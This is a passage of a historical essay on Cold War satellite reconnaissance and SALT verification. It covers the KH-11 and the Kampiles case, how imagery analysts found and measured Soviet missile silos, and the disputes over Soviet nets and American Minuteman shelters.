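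Perry was more worried about a long gap. The next generation would consist of a few expensive, long-lived satellites, and if three KH-11 missions failed in a row, the United States might lose coverage for six months to a year or more. He proposed storing simpler film satellites and their rockets, ready for launch in a crisis. GAMBIT could also fly at unusual heights. In 1970, when CORONA was running out and HEXAGON was not yet reliable, the National Reconnaissance Office paid for kits that would let GAMBIT photograph wide areas from above 300 miles. In the 1960s, one GAMBIT accidentally operated below 60 miles and returned quite good pictures. These proposals were partly insurance against Soviet interference, but a satellite launched at short notice would also leave Soviet units much less time to prepare for its first passes.

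He also wanted an experiment in which an American military unit would build dummy anti-missile sites around the United States while satellite operators tried to find them. Amrom Katz, a RAND analyst, had suggested such contests between "hiders and finders" in 1961. One objection had been that they would waste film on American targets. The KH-11 satellite would remove that objection because it used no film.

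### The KH-11 and William Kampiles

The KH-11 also lacked some of the clues trackers used to recognise a photographic satellite. It dropped no film capsules, and its designers meant it to stay in orbit much longer than the three to six months that film satellites lasted. The Soviets could track it by radar without learning that it carried a camera.

American secrecy made the guess harder. *Cover, Deception, and Perception Related to NRO Launches* (1995), an unfinished draft from the National Reconnaissance Office, traces the secrecy policy to a plan called Raincoat. Air Force Under Secretary Joseph Charyk and Colonel John Martin devised the plan after debates in 1960 about whether the Air Force could run a secret satellite programme. It stopped publicity for every Air Force space project, sensitive or not, so that a lack of publicity would not reveal which launches were for reconnaissance.

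Unnamed officials told Wilson in November 1978 that the Soviets had "misclassified" the KH-11 as a satellite that took no photographs, and that for more than a year Soviet units did not bother to hide from it. An *Aviation Week* journalist later gave a similar account in AmericaSpace's *The Inside Story of How Aviation Week’s Decision to Sit on One* (2016). An official named Jones, who was asking the magazine to hold its story about the satellite, told him that Soviet speakers in intercepted conversations had discussed the new payload a good deal and concluded that it was probably an advanced weather satellite. As a result, Jones said, crews were leaving silo doors open and new aircraft uncovered when it passed.

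The officials told Wilson that the Soviets discovered their mistake from William Kampiles, a former CIA employee. *United States v. Kampiles* (Cummings, 1979), a federal appeals court judgment, recounts that Kampiles worked at CIA headquarters from March to November 1977 as a watch officer, monitoring reports from around the world. Copy 155 of the KH-11's top-secret technical manual was in a file near his desk. According to the charges, he gave a Soviet representative in Athens the first part of the manual on 23 February 1978 and the rest on 2 March. He received $3,000.

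Kampiles came to the CIA's attention when he wrote to a colleague there about his meetings with the Russian, whom he claimed to have fooled into recruiting him. He confessed to the FBI in August 1978, but at his trial he returned to his story that he had passed only harmless material. The government supported the confession with his travel and bank records and evidence that Copy 155 was missing. The jury convicted him on all six counts, the judge sentenced him to 40 years, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

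At the trial, Leslie Dirks, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, testified that the manual could be extremely valuable to the Soviet Union. He also called the satellite vital to monitoring arms-limitation agreements, according to Zimmer (1978) in *CIA Official Testifies at Spy Trial*, an Associated Press report. The manual explained the system to people who used its photographs. It had not been closely held, and there were 350 copies, according to *CIA Employee Convicted of Espionage*, a press report on the verdict.

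None of this evidence establishes what Soviet trackers believed before the sale. The charges concerned the manual, so the jury did not have to decide whether anyone in Moscow had taken the KH-11 for a weather satellite. That claim depends on Wilson's unnamed officials and on one journalist's memory of a conversation from decades before he described it. The two versions agree, but they may come from the same intercepts. Harris's account of HEXAGON is another reason for caution. If Soviet listeners learned details of that satellite from contractors' telephone calls before its launch, they had the same opportunity with the KH-11. Even so, the mistake is plausible, because the new satellite behaved so differently from the old ones.

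The change after the sale is less certain. Wilson's sources said the Soviets had begun moving some weapons out of the KH-11's view at certain points on its route. Many intelligence specialists blamed the manual, but officials stressed they could not be sure it was the only reason. Soviet units had not stopped hiding before 1978. HEXAGON and GAMBIT were still flying, and OMEGA presumably still gave warning of them. If the officials were right, the KH-11's advantage was seeing the same units when they thought no camera was overhead.

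### What fits between passes

The intelligence specialists told Wilson that the loss of the manual was a disaster, but Carter administration officials said that it had not destroyed their ability to monitor arms control. Both could be right. The Soviets could easily move the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile, and the Backfire bomber out of sight, but the Interim Agreement limited neither. It did limit ICBM silos and missile submarines, and a crew could not move a silo, or a submarine under construction, each time a satellite passed over.

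Emissions are the easiest thing to hide on a schedule, since an operator only has to flip a switch. Between passes, a crew could also try out a vehicle or raise a missile on its launcher and have everything back indoors within the hour. ICBM launches were harder to hide. Perry lists an American satellite system, known as 647, that detected their heat from synchronous orbit. At that height, about 36,000 kilometres, a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and can watch the same region all the time, so the Soviets could not wait for it to pass. The system often missed rockets with less than 10,000 pounds of thrust, which made cruise missiles much harder to monitor than ICBMs.

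Timing work to avoid satellite passes does not help much to hide construction, because building takes too long. Perry thought film satellites already flew often enough to make major building projects difficult to conceal, despite the gaps between flights. He was less confident about smaller or unfamiliar installations, where crews might work between passes and also use darkness and seasonal cloud as cover. Harris was concerned enough about night work to recommend intelligence agreements with the countries bordering the Soviet Union, so that the United States could watch important areas around the clock. But even if a crew digs at night, a satellite can photograph the hole, the heap of earth and the road on its next clear daylight pass, unless the crew puts a roof over them first.

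## How imagery analysts found and counted Soviet missile silos

A crew digging a missile silo could not clear the work away before each satellite pass, so American analysts had several chances to see it before the builders covered it. Many of these analysts worked at the National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) or in the CIA's Imagery Analysis Division. They learned what a silo site looked like at each stage of construction, and by the late 1960s they were confident that they would detect any new missile complex.

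### From open pit to covered silo

NPIC's *Type III Soviet ICBM Launch Sites* (1963) describes sites where one control bunker served three silos. Site F at the Verkhnyaya Salda complex, in the Urals, is a useful example because NPIC had photographs of it during construction and after builders filled in the excavation.

An analyst looking for a new complex could start with the railways. Cement, steel and missiles were too heavy to bring far by road, so a new spur ending at an unloading yard in a forest, with no mine or factory nearby, was worth examining closely. Roads branched out from the yard and dead-ended at the separate launch sites. The Missile Troops had warned their own officers about this pattern in 1961.

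The builders then dug a pit, which at a typical Type III site was about 150 metres long and 45 wide, with a notch of 60 by 45 metres on one side. They put the control bunker in the notch and the three silos in a straight line along the main pit, 55 metres apart. They seem to have started the concrete work on all four at about the same time. Two smaller bunkers, for equipment or fuel, appeared later between the silos. Analysts had mistaken these two bunkers for silos in earlier reports, which could have made them miscount the launchers at every site of this type.

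Analysts could see so much at this stage that a net over the pit would have hidden a lot from them. The Americans complained of this when a net appeared over a test silo in 1977.

Much less was visible once the builders had put the earth back. The clearest objects were three rectangular covers, each about 24 by 12 metres, exactly where the silos had been and set at an angle to the line of the old pit. A road shaped like a racetrack, roughly 260 metres long, ran around them. The control bunker was now a mound, and the analysts could not identify an entrance. The equipment bunkers could no longer be seen, but at Site F the snow had melted directly above them, probably because of vents underneath.

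The covers alone did not prove that a missile was underneath. At hardened sites for shorter-range missiles, NPIC had seen an identical cover on what it called a "portal silo", as distinct from the missile silos. An analyst had to know where the cover was relative to the control bunker, and preferably what the hole had looked like when it was open.

Analysts also looked for fences and housing. The strip of forest cleared along a fence is much easier to see than the fence itself. CIA's *Analysis of Soviet Type III-C ICBM Launch Sites*, on a later design with one silo at each site, notes that a permanent support facility was being built near each silo. The analysts concluded that a crew would live there. They also expected every site in a complex to get a well-engineered road eventually. They could judge from these signs that a site was ready for use, but a photograph of a closed silo could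 not show whether it held a missile.

### Repeated coverage and known prototypes

A single picture of a pit could mean many things, so analysts relied on comparing pictures from different dates. NPIC's *Possible AMM-Associated Activity Moscow Area, USSR* (1965) shows the method, though it concerns missile-defence sites. One table tracks each building across satellite missions, with entries such as "construction continues" and "no apparent change". When analysts could not see a site, they noted whether cloud had covered it or the satellite had not photographed it. Without these notes, readers could have mistaken a cloudy month for a month without building work.

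Analysts could also use old film to date an object months later, even if it had meant nothing to them when the satellite photographed it. Satellites photographed a large radar south-west of Moscow, which the Americans called DOG HOUSE, on nine missions between the summer of 1964 and March 1965. When analysts noticed an unfamiliar structure nearby, probably an antenna, they went back through the earlier pictures. They found that its roof had grown from west to east, and that the builders had closed a gap in the middle between July and October 1964.

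The large number of single-silo sites also helped the CIA's analysts. They had identified 67 at six new complexes since early 1964, and on any given date the builders had reached different stages at different sites. The analysts could arrange the best pictures of each stage in order, whichever silo they came from. They could then place a newly found pit in the sequence and estimate how far the work had gone.

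The analysts also compared the new silos with prototypes at Tyuratam, the test centre in Kazakhstan. According to the CIA, six launch sites there appeared identical in layout and construction technique. Three had taken about as long to build as the silos at the new complexes, while the other three were built considerably faster. From this comparison and the missiles under test, the analysts judged that the new silos were probably for the SS-9, a heavy liquid-fuelled missile.

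Such comparisons work only if the builders reuse designs. A T-shaped building at the Moscow sites, for example, had no counterpart at the anti-missile test centre at Sary Shagan, although other buildings did match. The analysts could measure the T-shaped building and describe its construction, but they had no prototype from which to infer its purpose.

### Measuring from above

Once analysts knew a photograph's scale, they could measure an object's length and width directly. They calculated its height from its shadow. On level ground, the height is *s* × tan *a*, where *s* is the length of the shadow and *a* is the sun's angle above the horizon. The date, time and latitude give the angle. One type of building at the Moscow sites was 35 feet (about 10.7 metres) high, so it would cast an 18.5-metre shadow with the sun at 30 degrees.

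Analysts can measure an object's height without using its shadow if they have a stereo pair, two pictures of the same place taken from different positions. The top of a tall object shifts relative to its base between the two pictures. If one camera looks 15 degrees forward and the other 15 degrees back, the roof of a 10-metre building shifts by 2 × 10 × tan 15°, or about 5.4 metres at ground scale. An analyst viewing the pair through a stereoscope sees the building in three dimensions and can measure this shift.

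Neither technique always worked. At DOG HOUSE, deep shadow hid the north side of the probable antenna, and the analysts lacked the stereo coverage they needed to work out its shape. Holes were even harder to measure. CIA's *Mensural Data on Single Silo Control Bunkers and Interferometers* gives the excavation for a control bunker as about 75 metres long and at least 40 wide, but the analysts could not measure its depth from the photographs. The pit was large enough for more than one building of the kind they had identified, and they could report only that they had seen no sign of another.

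Silo widths became important under SALT because the limit on enlarging silos was meant to stop the Soviets from putting the SS-9 in silos dug for the smaller SS-11. For a silo 6 metres across, a 15 percent increase is 90 centimetres, only slightly more than HEXAGON's resolution of about 75. GAMBIT's best pictures, with a resolution of about 15 centimetres, made the width much easier to measure, provided the shaft was open when the satellite passed. As of 1963, NPIC had measured the inside diameter of a Type III silo with real confidence only once. The CIA analysts also warned that with very small widths, a slight error in scale or in placing the measuring point could make a significant difference. Halation, the glow that spreads around a bright object on film, could do the same.

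### Heat, darkness and radio signals

The melted snow at Site F was a heat signal that showed up on ordinary film. An infrared camera could in principle have recorded the warm vents directly, even at night, and imaging radar can work through both cloud and darkness. But neither seems to have contributed much to the silo count. Amrom Katz, the RAND analyst who had proposed the contests between hiders and finders, wrote in notes for the NRO around 1970 that "we are blind at night". Analysts usually answered that whatever the Soviets built at night would still be there in the morning, but that argument is weak for work done inside a building.

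Telemetry, the radio signals from missile test flights, helped analysts work out what kind of missile the silos were for. The Black Vault's *The Soviet Land-Based Ballistic Missile Program, 1945-1972* (1973), a declassified American history, recounts that the eavesdroppers were badly prepared at first. After the Second World War they had concentrated on communications in the high-frequency band and below, and they lacked equipment for higher-frequency signals from fast-moving missiles. By the late 1960s, according to The Space Review, they were using ground stations around the edge of the Soviet Union, and ships and aircraft beneath the paths of the returning warheads.

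Analysts could then connect the two kinds of evidence. Photographs of Tyuratam showed which silo design the Soviets were using for tests, telemetry showed how the missile performed, and photographs of the complexes showed how many similar silos they had dug. This took time. The Soviet Union began testing the SS-19 in April 1973, but Raymond McCrory, who ran the CIA's SALT support staff, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that analysts could not determine the missile's volume with any precision until later.

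### Keeping the list

The Guided Missile and Astronautics Intelligence Committee (GMAIC) published a reference list of deployed missile sites every two months, with NPIC's help. Some entries were less certain than others. The CIA's count of 67 single-silo sites, for instance, included two that the analysts called probable and three that they called only possible, leaving 62 firm identifications.

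The analysts also had to decide when a building programme was over. According to the CIA's *Soviet Type IIIA ICBM Launch Sites*, the Soviet Union stopped deploying one version of the three-silo site in March 1965, after completing 23 of them, and later photographs showed no significant change. If each site had three silos, there were 69 launchers. This record is valuable because analysts kept checking the sites after the work stopped.

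By the mid-1970s, analysts were also counting the silos taken out of service. The SALT procedures required the Soviet Union to dismantle old launchers as new submarine missiles replaced them. According to CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976), 67 launchers should have been dismantled by early October of that year. Analysts considered at least 39 fully dismantled and the work on 20 more essentially complete, which leaves up to eight unaccounted for. Graybeal, the former American commissioner, thought checking every detail of such nearly demolished sites wasted intelligence resources.

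The count of submarine launchers was less exact. Moscow had to start retiring old missiles once it reached 740 of these launchers. In 1975 the CIA expected it to report six new ones above that level, but it reported 23. McCrory testified that the analysts checked and found the Soviet figure correct. The disagreement was partly about whether a submarine had begun its sea trials, a briefer event than the digging of a silo.

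### The estimates of 1965 and 1968

In 1965 the American intelligence agencies assessed how well the Soviet Union could hide its strategic weapons. Their National Intelligence Estimate, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Concealing Strategic Weapon Programs*, found that the Soviets used concealment at every phase of a programme. It had worked best during research and development, and less well once they began testing a complete system. The agencies believed that it had not hidden any large deployment.

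This pattern fits what the analysts could see. Research happens indoors, in laboratories that look much like any others. Missiles are tested outdoors, and in flight they give off heat and radio signals. Deployment requires dozens or hundreds of construction sites, which satellites can photograph over long periods. The agencies added that different collection methods together revealed more than any one alone, so hiding a programme completely would require a costly variety of precautions. They thought the Soviet Union could conceal more than it did but had too little incentive to try, and they attributed part of the existing concealment to the general secrecy of Soviet society.

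They were much less reassuring about timing. They expected new weapons to have been in development for several years before anyone in the West noticed, and they thought this delay would probably grow as the technology became more complex. They thought there was a good chance of detecting large violations of an arms-control agreement, but they could not guarantee detecting them early enough to prevent a significant Soviet lead. They could not promise to detect any small additions to the Soviet force.

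Three years later, in 1968, the analysts were bolder. The Space Review quotes their flat statement that the past year had brought no new ICBM complexes. They relied on CORONA's search photographs, and had good reason to trust them, because they had already found six new complexes in a few years and each was a group of widely separated pits with its own roads and housing.

But the statement is only about complexes, so a few extra silos at an existing one would not have contradicted it. It also assumes that someone had examined the film. Katz wrote in his notes for the NRO that American satellites photographed many areas of the Soviet Union that nobody searched carefully, because there was much more film than the analysts could study in detail. CORONA might therefore have photographed a small, unfamiliar site without anyone noticing it.

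### The extra silos of 1973

In 1973, soon after the Interim Agreement, American analysts saw that the Soviet Union was building additional silos of an unfamiliar design, which they called Type III-X, at a number of existing launch sites. If the silos were for missiles, they broke the agreement's freeze on new ICBM launchers. Graybeal later ranked the issue second in importance to American security among the eight that the United States raised under SALT I.

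When the Americans raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, the Soviet side replied that the silos were hardened launch-control facilities, protected posts from which crews would command missiles in other silos. This was plausible but hard to check from orbit, because a control post in a vertical shaft needs much the same excavation and concrete as a launcher, and a heavy cover hides the contents of both. NPIC had noticed ten years earlier that a silo with another purpose could have the same kind of cover as a missile silo. The Soviet Union might also use a shaft for control equipment at first and put a missile in it later.

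The two governments discussed the silos through 1975 and 1976 while the United States collected more evidence. According to the State Department's compliance report, printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, the United States closed the question in early 1977 because it had concluded the Soviets were using the silos for launch control. It reserved the right to reopen the matter if new activity justified it.

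The public account does not list the evidence, but NPIC's *New Type of Antenna Identified at Type III-X Launch Control Facilities* (1978) shows the kind of detail analysts watched. Until about the first half of 1977, the masts the Soviets installed at these silos had two horizontal booms, each carrying a Yagi aerial, a type common on rooftops for television. The Soviets then switched to a mast about 26 metres high with a diagonal boom. Analysts already knew this second type from the command bunkers of two other missile complexes and from an older launch-control facility at Yoshkar-Ola. They had found both types within ten of the twelve complexes that housed the newest missiles.

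The disputed silos had the same communications equipment as known command bunkers. This is good evidence that they did similar jobs, because a control post has to communicate with its superiors. An antenna mast cannot prove that a shaft contains no missile, but to fake this evidence the Soviets would have had to put misleading antennas on launchers across most of the force and keep changing them to match those at the real command posts. The American decision to close the case looks sound, particularly as it depended on continued observation.

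The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* put the silos first on its list of alleged Soviet violations of the Interim Agreement. It argued that a legalistic defence of the SALT record could be self-defeating if American officials neglected the political context of the negotiations. This criticism concerns how the United States handled ambiguity, and is not evidence that the silos held missiles.

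### Concealment that nobody found

The analysts knew a good deal about the silos they had found, but all their evidence about Soviet concealment came from attempts that had at least partly failed. The 1965 estimate begins with the problem that American intelligence would not know about a weapon the Soviet Union had hidden completely, and nobody could prove that no such weapon existed.

Katz developed the point in his notes for the NRO after reading a CIA report that called Soviet attempts to deceive satellite cameras about strategic missiles infrequent and mostly "poorly contrived". He agreed that if these attempts were the best the Soviets could do, they were not very good at deception, but he thought they might want the Americans to believe that. A badly camouflaged site could be meant to keep analysts busy while the important work went on somewhere else. Katz had no example of this, and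 claimed only that the chance was not negligible. He also objected to the CIA's habit of judging future camouflage by past Soviet practice, since the Soviets were free to change how they built missile sites.

Katz's favourite hiding place was a light factory, a plain rectangular building perhaps 30 to 75 metres wide and 45 to 185 metres long. An analyst could recognise an aluminium plant from the air by its shape, but could not tell whether a light factory made batteries or toys. Katz imagined ordinary work continuing around the inside edge by day. At night a crew would dig a shaft in the middle, clean up the dirt and install an SS-9 missile. A shaft 5 metres wide and 35 metres deep would produce nearly 700 cubic metres of earth, or about 140 lorry loads of 5 cubic metres each. Spread over several months, those loads might not attract attention at a factory.

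Katz's audiences usually objected that a missile needs cables, bunkers and other buildings. He replied that a Polaris submarine carried sixteen missiles without any of these, so a designer could put the same launch tubes under a factory roof. A compact launcher is therefore possible, but a submarine also has a large crew and supplies its own power. The Soviets would have had to provide both on land without making the factory look unusual.

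They also objected that the Soviets might hide ten missiles but not 500. If analysts had an independent 1 percent chance of finding each one, they would have about a 90 percent chance of missing all ten, but less than a 1 percent chance of missing all 500. Katz answered that the cases were not independent, because a method that worked at one factory would probably work at the others. He was right, but a shared method also helps the analysts, because once they recognise one disguised factory, they know what to look for at the other 499 and can go back through years of old film.

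Katz gave another example of how much could stay hidden. A Soviet diplomat told him in 1962 that the authorities had discovered a huge store of German bombs at Kursk the year before. Removing them by freight train had taken months, and Katz concluded that thousands of tons had lain there undetected for at least 17 years. The example shows that failing to find something proves little when nobody is searching the right place, but it is a weak comparison with a missile force, because abandoned bombs need no crew, electricity or communications.

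The American silo count was therefore a minimum. In 1965 the agencies had strong grounds for thinking it unlikely that the Soviets could hide enough launchers to change the strategic balance, but they could not measure how many smaller things they had missed.

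## Nets and shelters over missile silos, 1972 to 1979

Both governments put covers over missile work in the 1970s. Soviet concealment increased in 1974, and in 1977 a net appeared over a Soviet test silo. American crews kept shelters over some U.S. silos until 1979. Under the Interim Agreement, each side complained about the other's covers.

Most of the evidence comes from a compliance report that the State Department issued in July 1979 and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its September hearing. The Carter administration was then asking the Senate to approve SALT II, so it had a reason to present the disputes as settled. Soviet arguments appear only in American summaries.

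### The increase of 1974

American analysts had been watching Soviet concealment since before the 1972 signing, so they had a baseline for later pictures. In 1974 they saw substantially more concealment around strategic weapons programmes. According to the compliance report, it did not stop them from checking the agreements, but officials feared that it might if it kept growing. They raised this with the Soviets, and in early 1975 concluded that the concealment no longer appeared to be expanding.

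The State Department did not publish a list of the sites. The Heritage Foundation's 1978 critique of the SALT record described canvas covers and planking over large parts of a yard at Severomorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, where crews assembled and refitted missile submarines. It also mentioned similar reports from Khabarovsk, in Siberia. Heritage linked these covers to the 1974 increase, but the State Department did not mention them.

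The State Department claimed only that the use of covers had stopped growing. Heritage asked whether this careful wording meant that some covers had stayed up, and it probably did.

It is also unclear whether the American complaint had any effect. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner at the time, testified that the United States first raised compliance issues in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) at a special session in early 1975. Analysts reached their reassuring conclusion at about the same time, and they would have needed some months of pictures to see a trend level off. The growth may therefore have stopped before the Soviet delegation heard the complaint in Geneva. But Moscow could have learned of the complaint earlier, either from Henry Kissinger's private discussions of SALT with the Soviet ambassador or from articles about the alleged violations that several American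 publications had printed before the session.

### A net over a test silo

In early 1977 American analysts saw a large net over an ICBM test silo that Soviet crews were converting. Heritage presumed that the silo was at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, but the State Department did not name the range.

A net over a silo conversion mattered because silos could be enlarged by no more than 10 to 15 percent, and a conversion was one of the few times when a shaft stayed open long enough for analysts to measure it. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Americans had settled for this limit after the Soviets refused to restrict the volume of the missiles.

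Widening a silo also adds more volume than deepening it by the same percentage. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is π*d*²*l*/4, where *d* is the diameter and *l* the depth. A 15 percent increase in depth adds 15 percent to the volume, while the same increase in diameter adds 32 percent (1.15² = 1.32). Increasing both by 15 percent adds 52 percent (1.15³ = 1.52). Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, told Congress in 1972 that the limit allowed a 15 percent increase in one dimension, or a combination of the two, but not the full amount in both. Analysts therefore needed to measure the diameter to tell a permitted enlargement from a violation.

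Silo size was the only limit on missile size that satellites could check, but it was a loose one even when no net covered the silo. The Heritage Foundation put the volume of the SS-11 at 69 cubic metres and that of its replacement, the SS-19, at about 100, an increase of 45 percent, but acknowledged that American intelligence had not found silos enlarged beyond the limit. The Soviets had evidently made better use of the space inside. They could gain still more with a "cold launch", in which compressed gas pushes the missile out of the silo. Colin Gray, a defence analyst whom Heritage quoted, thought that this could increase the usable diameter by up to half.

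A net over one oversized silo at a test range could matter even though the silo itself would not have changed the military balance. Analysts used test silos as references for identifying what they later saw at operational bases, so covering one could make every later comparison harder.

The Soviets replied that the Interim Agreement did not apply to this activity. The State Department did not record their reasoning. They may have argued that the rule on dimensions concerned "modernization and replacement", while a separate statement allowed conversions at test ranges for testing and training. The Americans answered that any cover over work at a silo could reduce the confidence on which arms limits depended. The Soviets later removed the net without accepting the American interpretation.

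Heritage suspected that the Soviets removed the net because they had already learned what they needed from their tests, but it had no direct evidence. The State Department gave no date for the removal, so it is unclear whether the net came down halfway through the conversion, when analysts could have measured the shaft, or at the end, when they would have seen only a closed lid.

### The Minuteman shelters

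The United States was covering operational silos at the same time. From 1962 to 1972, crews building or modernising silos for the Minuteman, the main American ICBM, worked under shelters of 300 or 700 square feet (28 or 65 square metres). In 1973, under a programme to modernise the silos and harden them against attack, they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square metres).

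Between four and twelve of the new shelters were up at any time, and each stayed for ten days to four weeks, depending on the weather. Twelve shelters would cover only about 1 percent of the 1,054 American ICBM launchers at once, but the crews moved them from silo to silo. If the shelters were in constant use, four staying four weeks each would cover 52 silos a year, and twelve moving every ten days would cover almost 440. Over several years, the crews could have worked on a large part of the force under cover. Soviet analysts could compare pictures from before and after, but they could not see what the crews had done in between.

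The Soviets argued that the use of shelters over American missile silos could be deliberate concealment under Article V of the Interim Agreement and should stop. The Americans replied that the shelters were there to keep out the weather. Graybeal, who was commissioner when the Soviets began raising complaints in 1975, called this their only "legitimate and real" one. He thought they had raised another, about 177 disused American launchers, partly to match the number of American complaints. His successor, Robert Buchheim, said that the Soviets more or less insisted on an equal number of topics from each side. They may have raised the shelter complaint partly for the same reason, but the shelters did hide work on silos.

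The American defence of the new shelters was weak, because Article V exempted construction practices that were current in May 1972, when the largest shelter in use was 700 square feet, and the new ones were nearly four times that size. The State Department relied instead on the word "deliberate" and argued from the shelters' purpose, which satellite photographs cannot show, although it judged the Soviet net mainly by what the net hid.

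In early 1977, at about the time the net appeared, the two governments confirmed that neither should cover silos with shelters that impeded verification. The United States then reduced the size of its shelters by almost half, though they were still roughly twice as large as the biggest of 1972. When the Soviets said that the smaller shelters also hindered their satellites, the Americans answered that they had always complied with the agreement and did not need to do anything more.

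The Soviets returned to the subject in November 1978, during the SALT II negotiations. The new treaty would count missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads separately, so each side had to be able to recognise their launchers. The Soviet delegation said it was hard to distinguish silos for the Minuteman III, which carried several warheads, from those for the single-warhead Minuteman II, and that the shelters made it harder. The United States offered to give up the shelters and stopped using them in May 1979, a month before Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty.

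A common understanding in SALT II then banned shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification by national technical means. The rule omitted the word "deliberate", so bad weather would no longer be an excuse. It applied only to silos, though, and the treaty kept the general exemption for existing construction practices, which the submarine yards could go on using.

### Submarines and missiles in transit

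According to the Heritage Foundation, the Soviets said that covering some work areas in submarine yards was a standard practice much older than SALT. The Americans had tried to forestall this argument with their May 1972 statement on covered facilities, but Graybeal told the senators that unilateral statements did not bind the Soviet Union. The Soviet defence was sound if the yards had used similar covers before the signing, but much weaker if crews had extended the covers in 1974, for the same reason as the American defence of the larger Minuteman shelters.

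The Americans could check the limit on missile submarines without seeing inside the building sheds, because a submarine has to leave the yard before it is any use, and its missile hatches are visible along the deck. Heritage therefore went too far in concluding that the Soviet Union had made the main verification provisions almost worthless. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines with 950 launchers. Once the total passed 740 launchers, the Soviets had to finish dismantling an equal number of older launchers within four months of a new submarine leaving port for its sea trials. Under the procedures that the SCC worked out, moving a submarine within the port did not start the four months.

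Heritage's own complaint about submarine numbers suggests that the covers had not prevented a count. In June 1978 it reported that the Soviets had 64 missile submarines at sea, two over the limit. The Carter administration replied that the additional boats did not yet count because they had not completed sea trials. The two sides disagreed about when a submarine counted, but neither suggested that the covers hid an unknown number of them.

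The same rule gave the Americans some leverage. The Soviets were due to have dismantled 51 old launchers by early 1976, and they admitted that 41 were late. They accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement missiles begin sea trials until the dismantling was finished. Raymond McCrory, the CIA's SALT specialist, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that there was no evidence that the Soviets had ever had more operational launchers than the agreement allowed.

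Covered shipyards did deprive the Americans of some warning and technical detail. An analyst who sees a hull in sections can estimate when the boat will be ready and perhaps how it differs from earlier ones, but has months less time to do so if the boat is already finished when it first comes into view.

Hiding missiles in transit was easier to justify. The Interim Agreement limited launchers, so a covered missile on a railway wagon did not count toward any limit. Crews could lawfully hide it, even if American analysts then had to guess how many spare missiles the Soviets had or how large a new model was.

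### What the agreements left unprotected

Harris had analysed this gap in *Breakout Part I* in 1976, before the net appeared. He found "virtually no legal duty" to refrain from concealing features that the agreements did not limit, whether by old or new methods. He thought the wording could even be read as accepting deception as a legitimate part of the military competition.

Soviet engineers encoded some of the telemetry from their missile tests, which hid information about the missiles' performance. The State Department held that this would conflict with the Interim Agreement only if it impeded verification, and that it had not done so. The same practice could violate a new agreement if its limits could not be verified without the hidden data. SALT II therefore explicitly banned withholding telemetry when this impeded verification.

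Harris expected the gap to widen. He distinguished verification, which means checking whether a government is keeping an agreement, from warning, which means detecting whether the military balance is becoming dangerous. A government might keep every limit while improving the accuracy of its warheads, its ability to find submarines, or its missile-defence research. As such improvements became easier to hide, negotiators would be tempted to limit whatever satellites could still count, even if it mattered less. Information about the protected features would then make up a shrinking share of what each side needed to know.

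He was right about the law, and the choice to limit launchers rather than missiles is a good example of the temptation he described. Closing the gap would have required a ban on hiding almost anything of military value, which the United States would also have had trouble accepting, given how it had defended its own shelters.

The exemption for existing practices caused a separate problem of proof. American analysts had years of old film and could often check whether a yard had used covers before 1972, but a commissioner who showed the Soviets those photographs would reveal how good the cameras were. The United States could therefore be quite sure of its case while offering the Soviets little proof. Graybeal said that it could always show such photographs if its security was at stake, as it had in the Cuban missile crisis, but that it had not yet needed to.

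Heritage proposed that whoever hid something should have to prove that it was lawful. The Americans would then not have had to show what was under a Soviet net, but they would have had to give the Soviets such proof for every Minuteman silo under a shelter.

Graybeal preferred to leave "deliberate concealment" undefined. He argued that an exact definition would let the other side design measures that fell just outside it, and would reveal which signals American intelligence depended on. Looser wording let the Americans challenge whatever worried them, but the Soviets could do the same, as they did in the Minuteman dispute, where they had the better argument.

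### Complaining without giving too much away

The agreements were vague enough that what each side tolerated could become the working rule. Harris's argument for protesting early was, in effect, a warning that the Soviets might increase their countermeasures gradually, and that more of them would come to be accepted if the Americans did not protest in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC).

But Harris pointed out that the talks also let the Soviet Union test how well its security measures worked. When the Americans objected to the net, they confirmed that they had seen it and that it covered something they wanted to measure. If they said nothing about another site, Soviet officers might wonder whether the cover there had hidden it. Graybeal shared this concern and told the senators that the Soviets must not be able to use the SCC to collect intelligence.

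Both commissioners nevertheless thought the SCC had worked. In a written answer to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Buchheim said that in every case either the Soviets had stopped what they were doing or later information had removed the American concern. Graybeal knew of only one clear violation, the missed deadline for dismantling launchers, and that was a breach of the SCC's procedures. Buchheim also thought privacy made it easier to back down. Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in a closed meeting, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to the same accusation in public.

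The disputes over covers mostly support his view. The net came down, and the American shelters shrank and then disappeared, without either government admitting a breach. But the process was slow, and the larger shelters were in use for about six years before they were removed. The SCC deserves only part of the credit, because the Americans first raised the issue of the net in the SALT II negotiations and gave up the shelters there too. Both governments wanted a new treaty, so they had a reason to remove obstacles to it. They might not have had that reason in a quieter period.

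Senator John Glenn doubted that an administration would complain promptly after working so hard to sell a treaty. Graybeal answered that an unresolved question would do the treaty more harm than an early complaint. Senator Edmund Muskie worried more about the public, which heard specific accusations in the press but only general assurances from the government, and was more likely to believe the accusations. The committee had the hearing declassified and released it that November, with many answers deleted.

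## Mobile missiles, dummy launchers and decoy submarines

American analysts found mobile launchers for land-based missiles harder to count than silos or submarines. A mobile launcher is a large lorry or railway wagon that carries, raises and fires a missile, and its crew can keep it in a garage until they need it. In the 1980s the US government said the Soviet Union had probably deployed a banned mobile missile, the SS-16, at the Plesetsk test range, but admitted that it could not be sure.

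### Counting launchers that move

Suppose a satellite photographs three launchers at a base one day and four a week later. The base may have anywhere from four to seven launchers, or more if some stayed in their garages both times. Silos don't cause this problem because they don't move. Searching the surrounding country doesn't help much, because a launcher that drives for six hours at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 180 kilometres of its base, an area of about 100,000 square kilometres. It has to stay near a road, but it can stop under trees.

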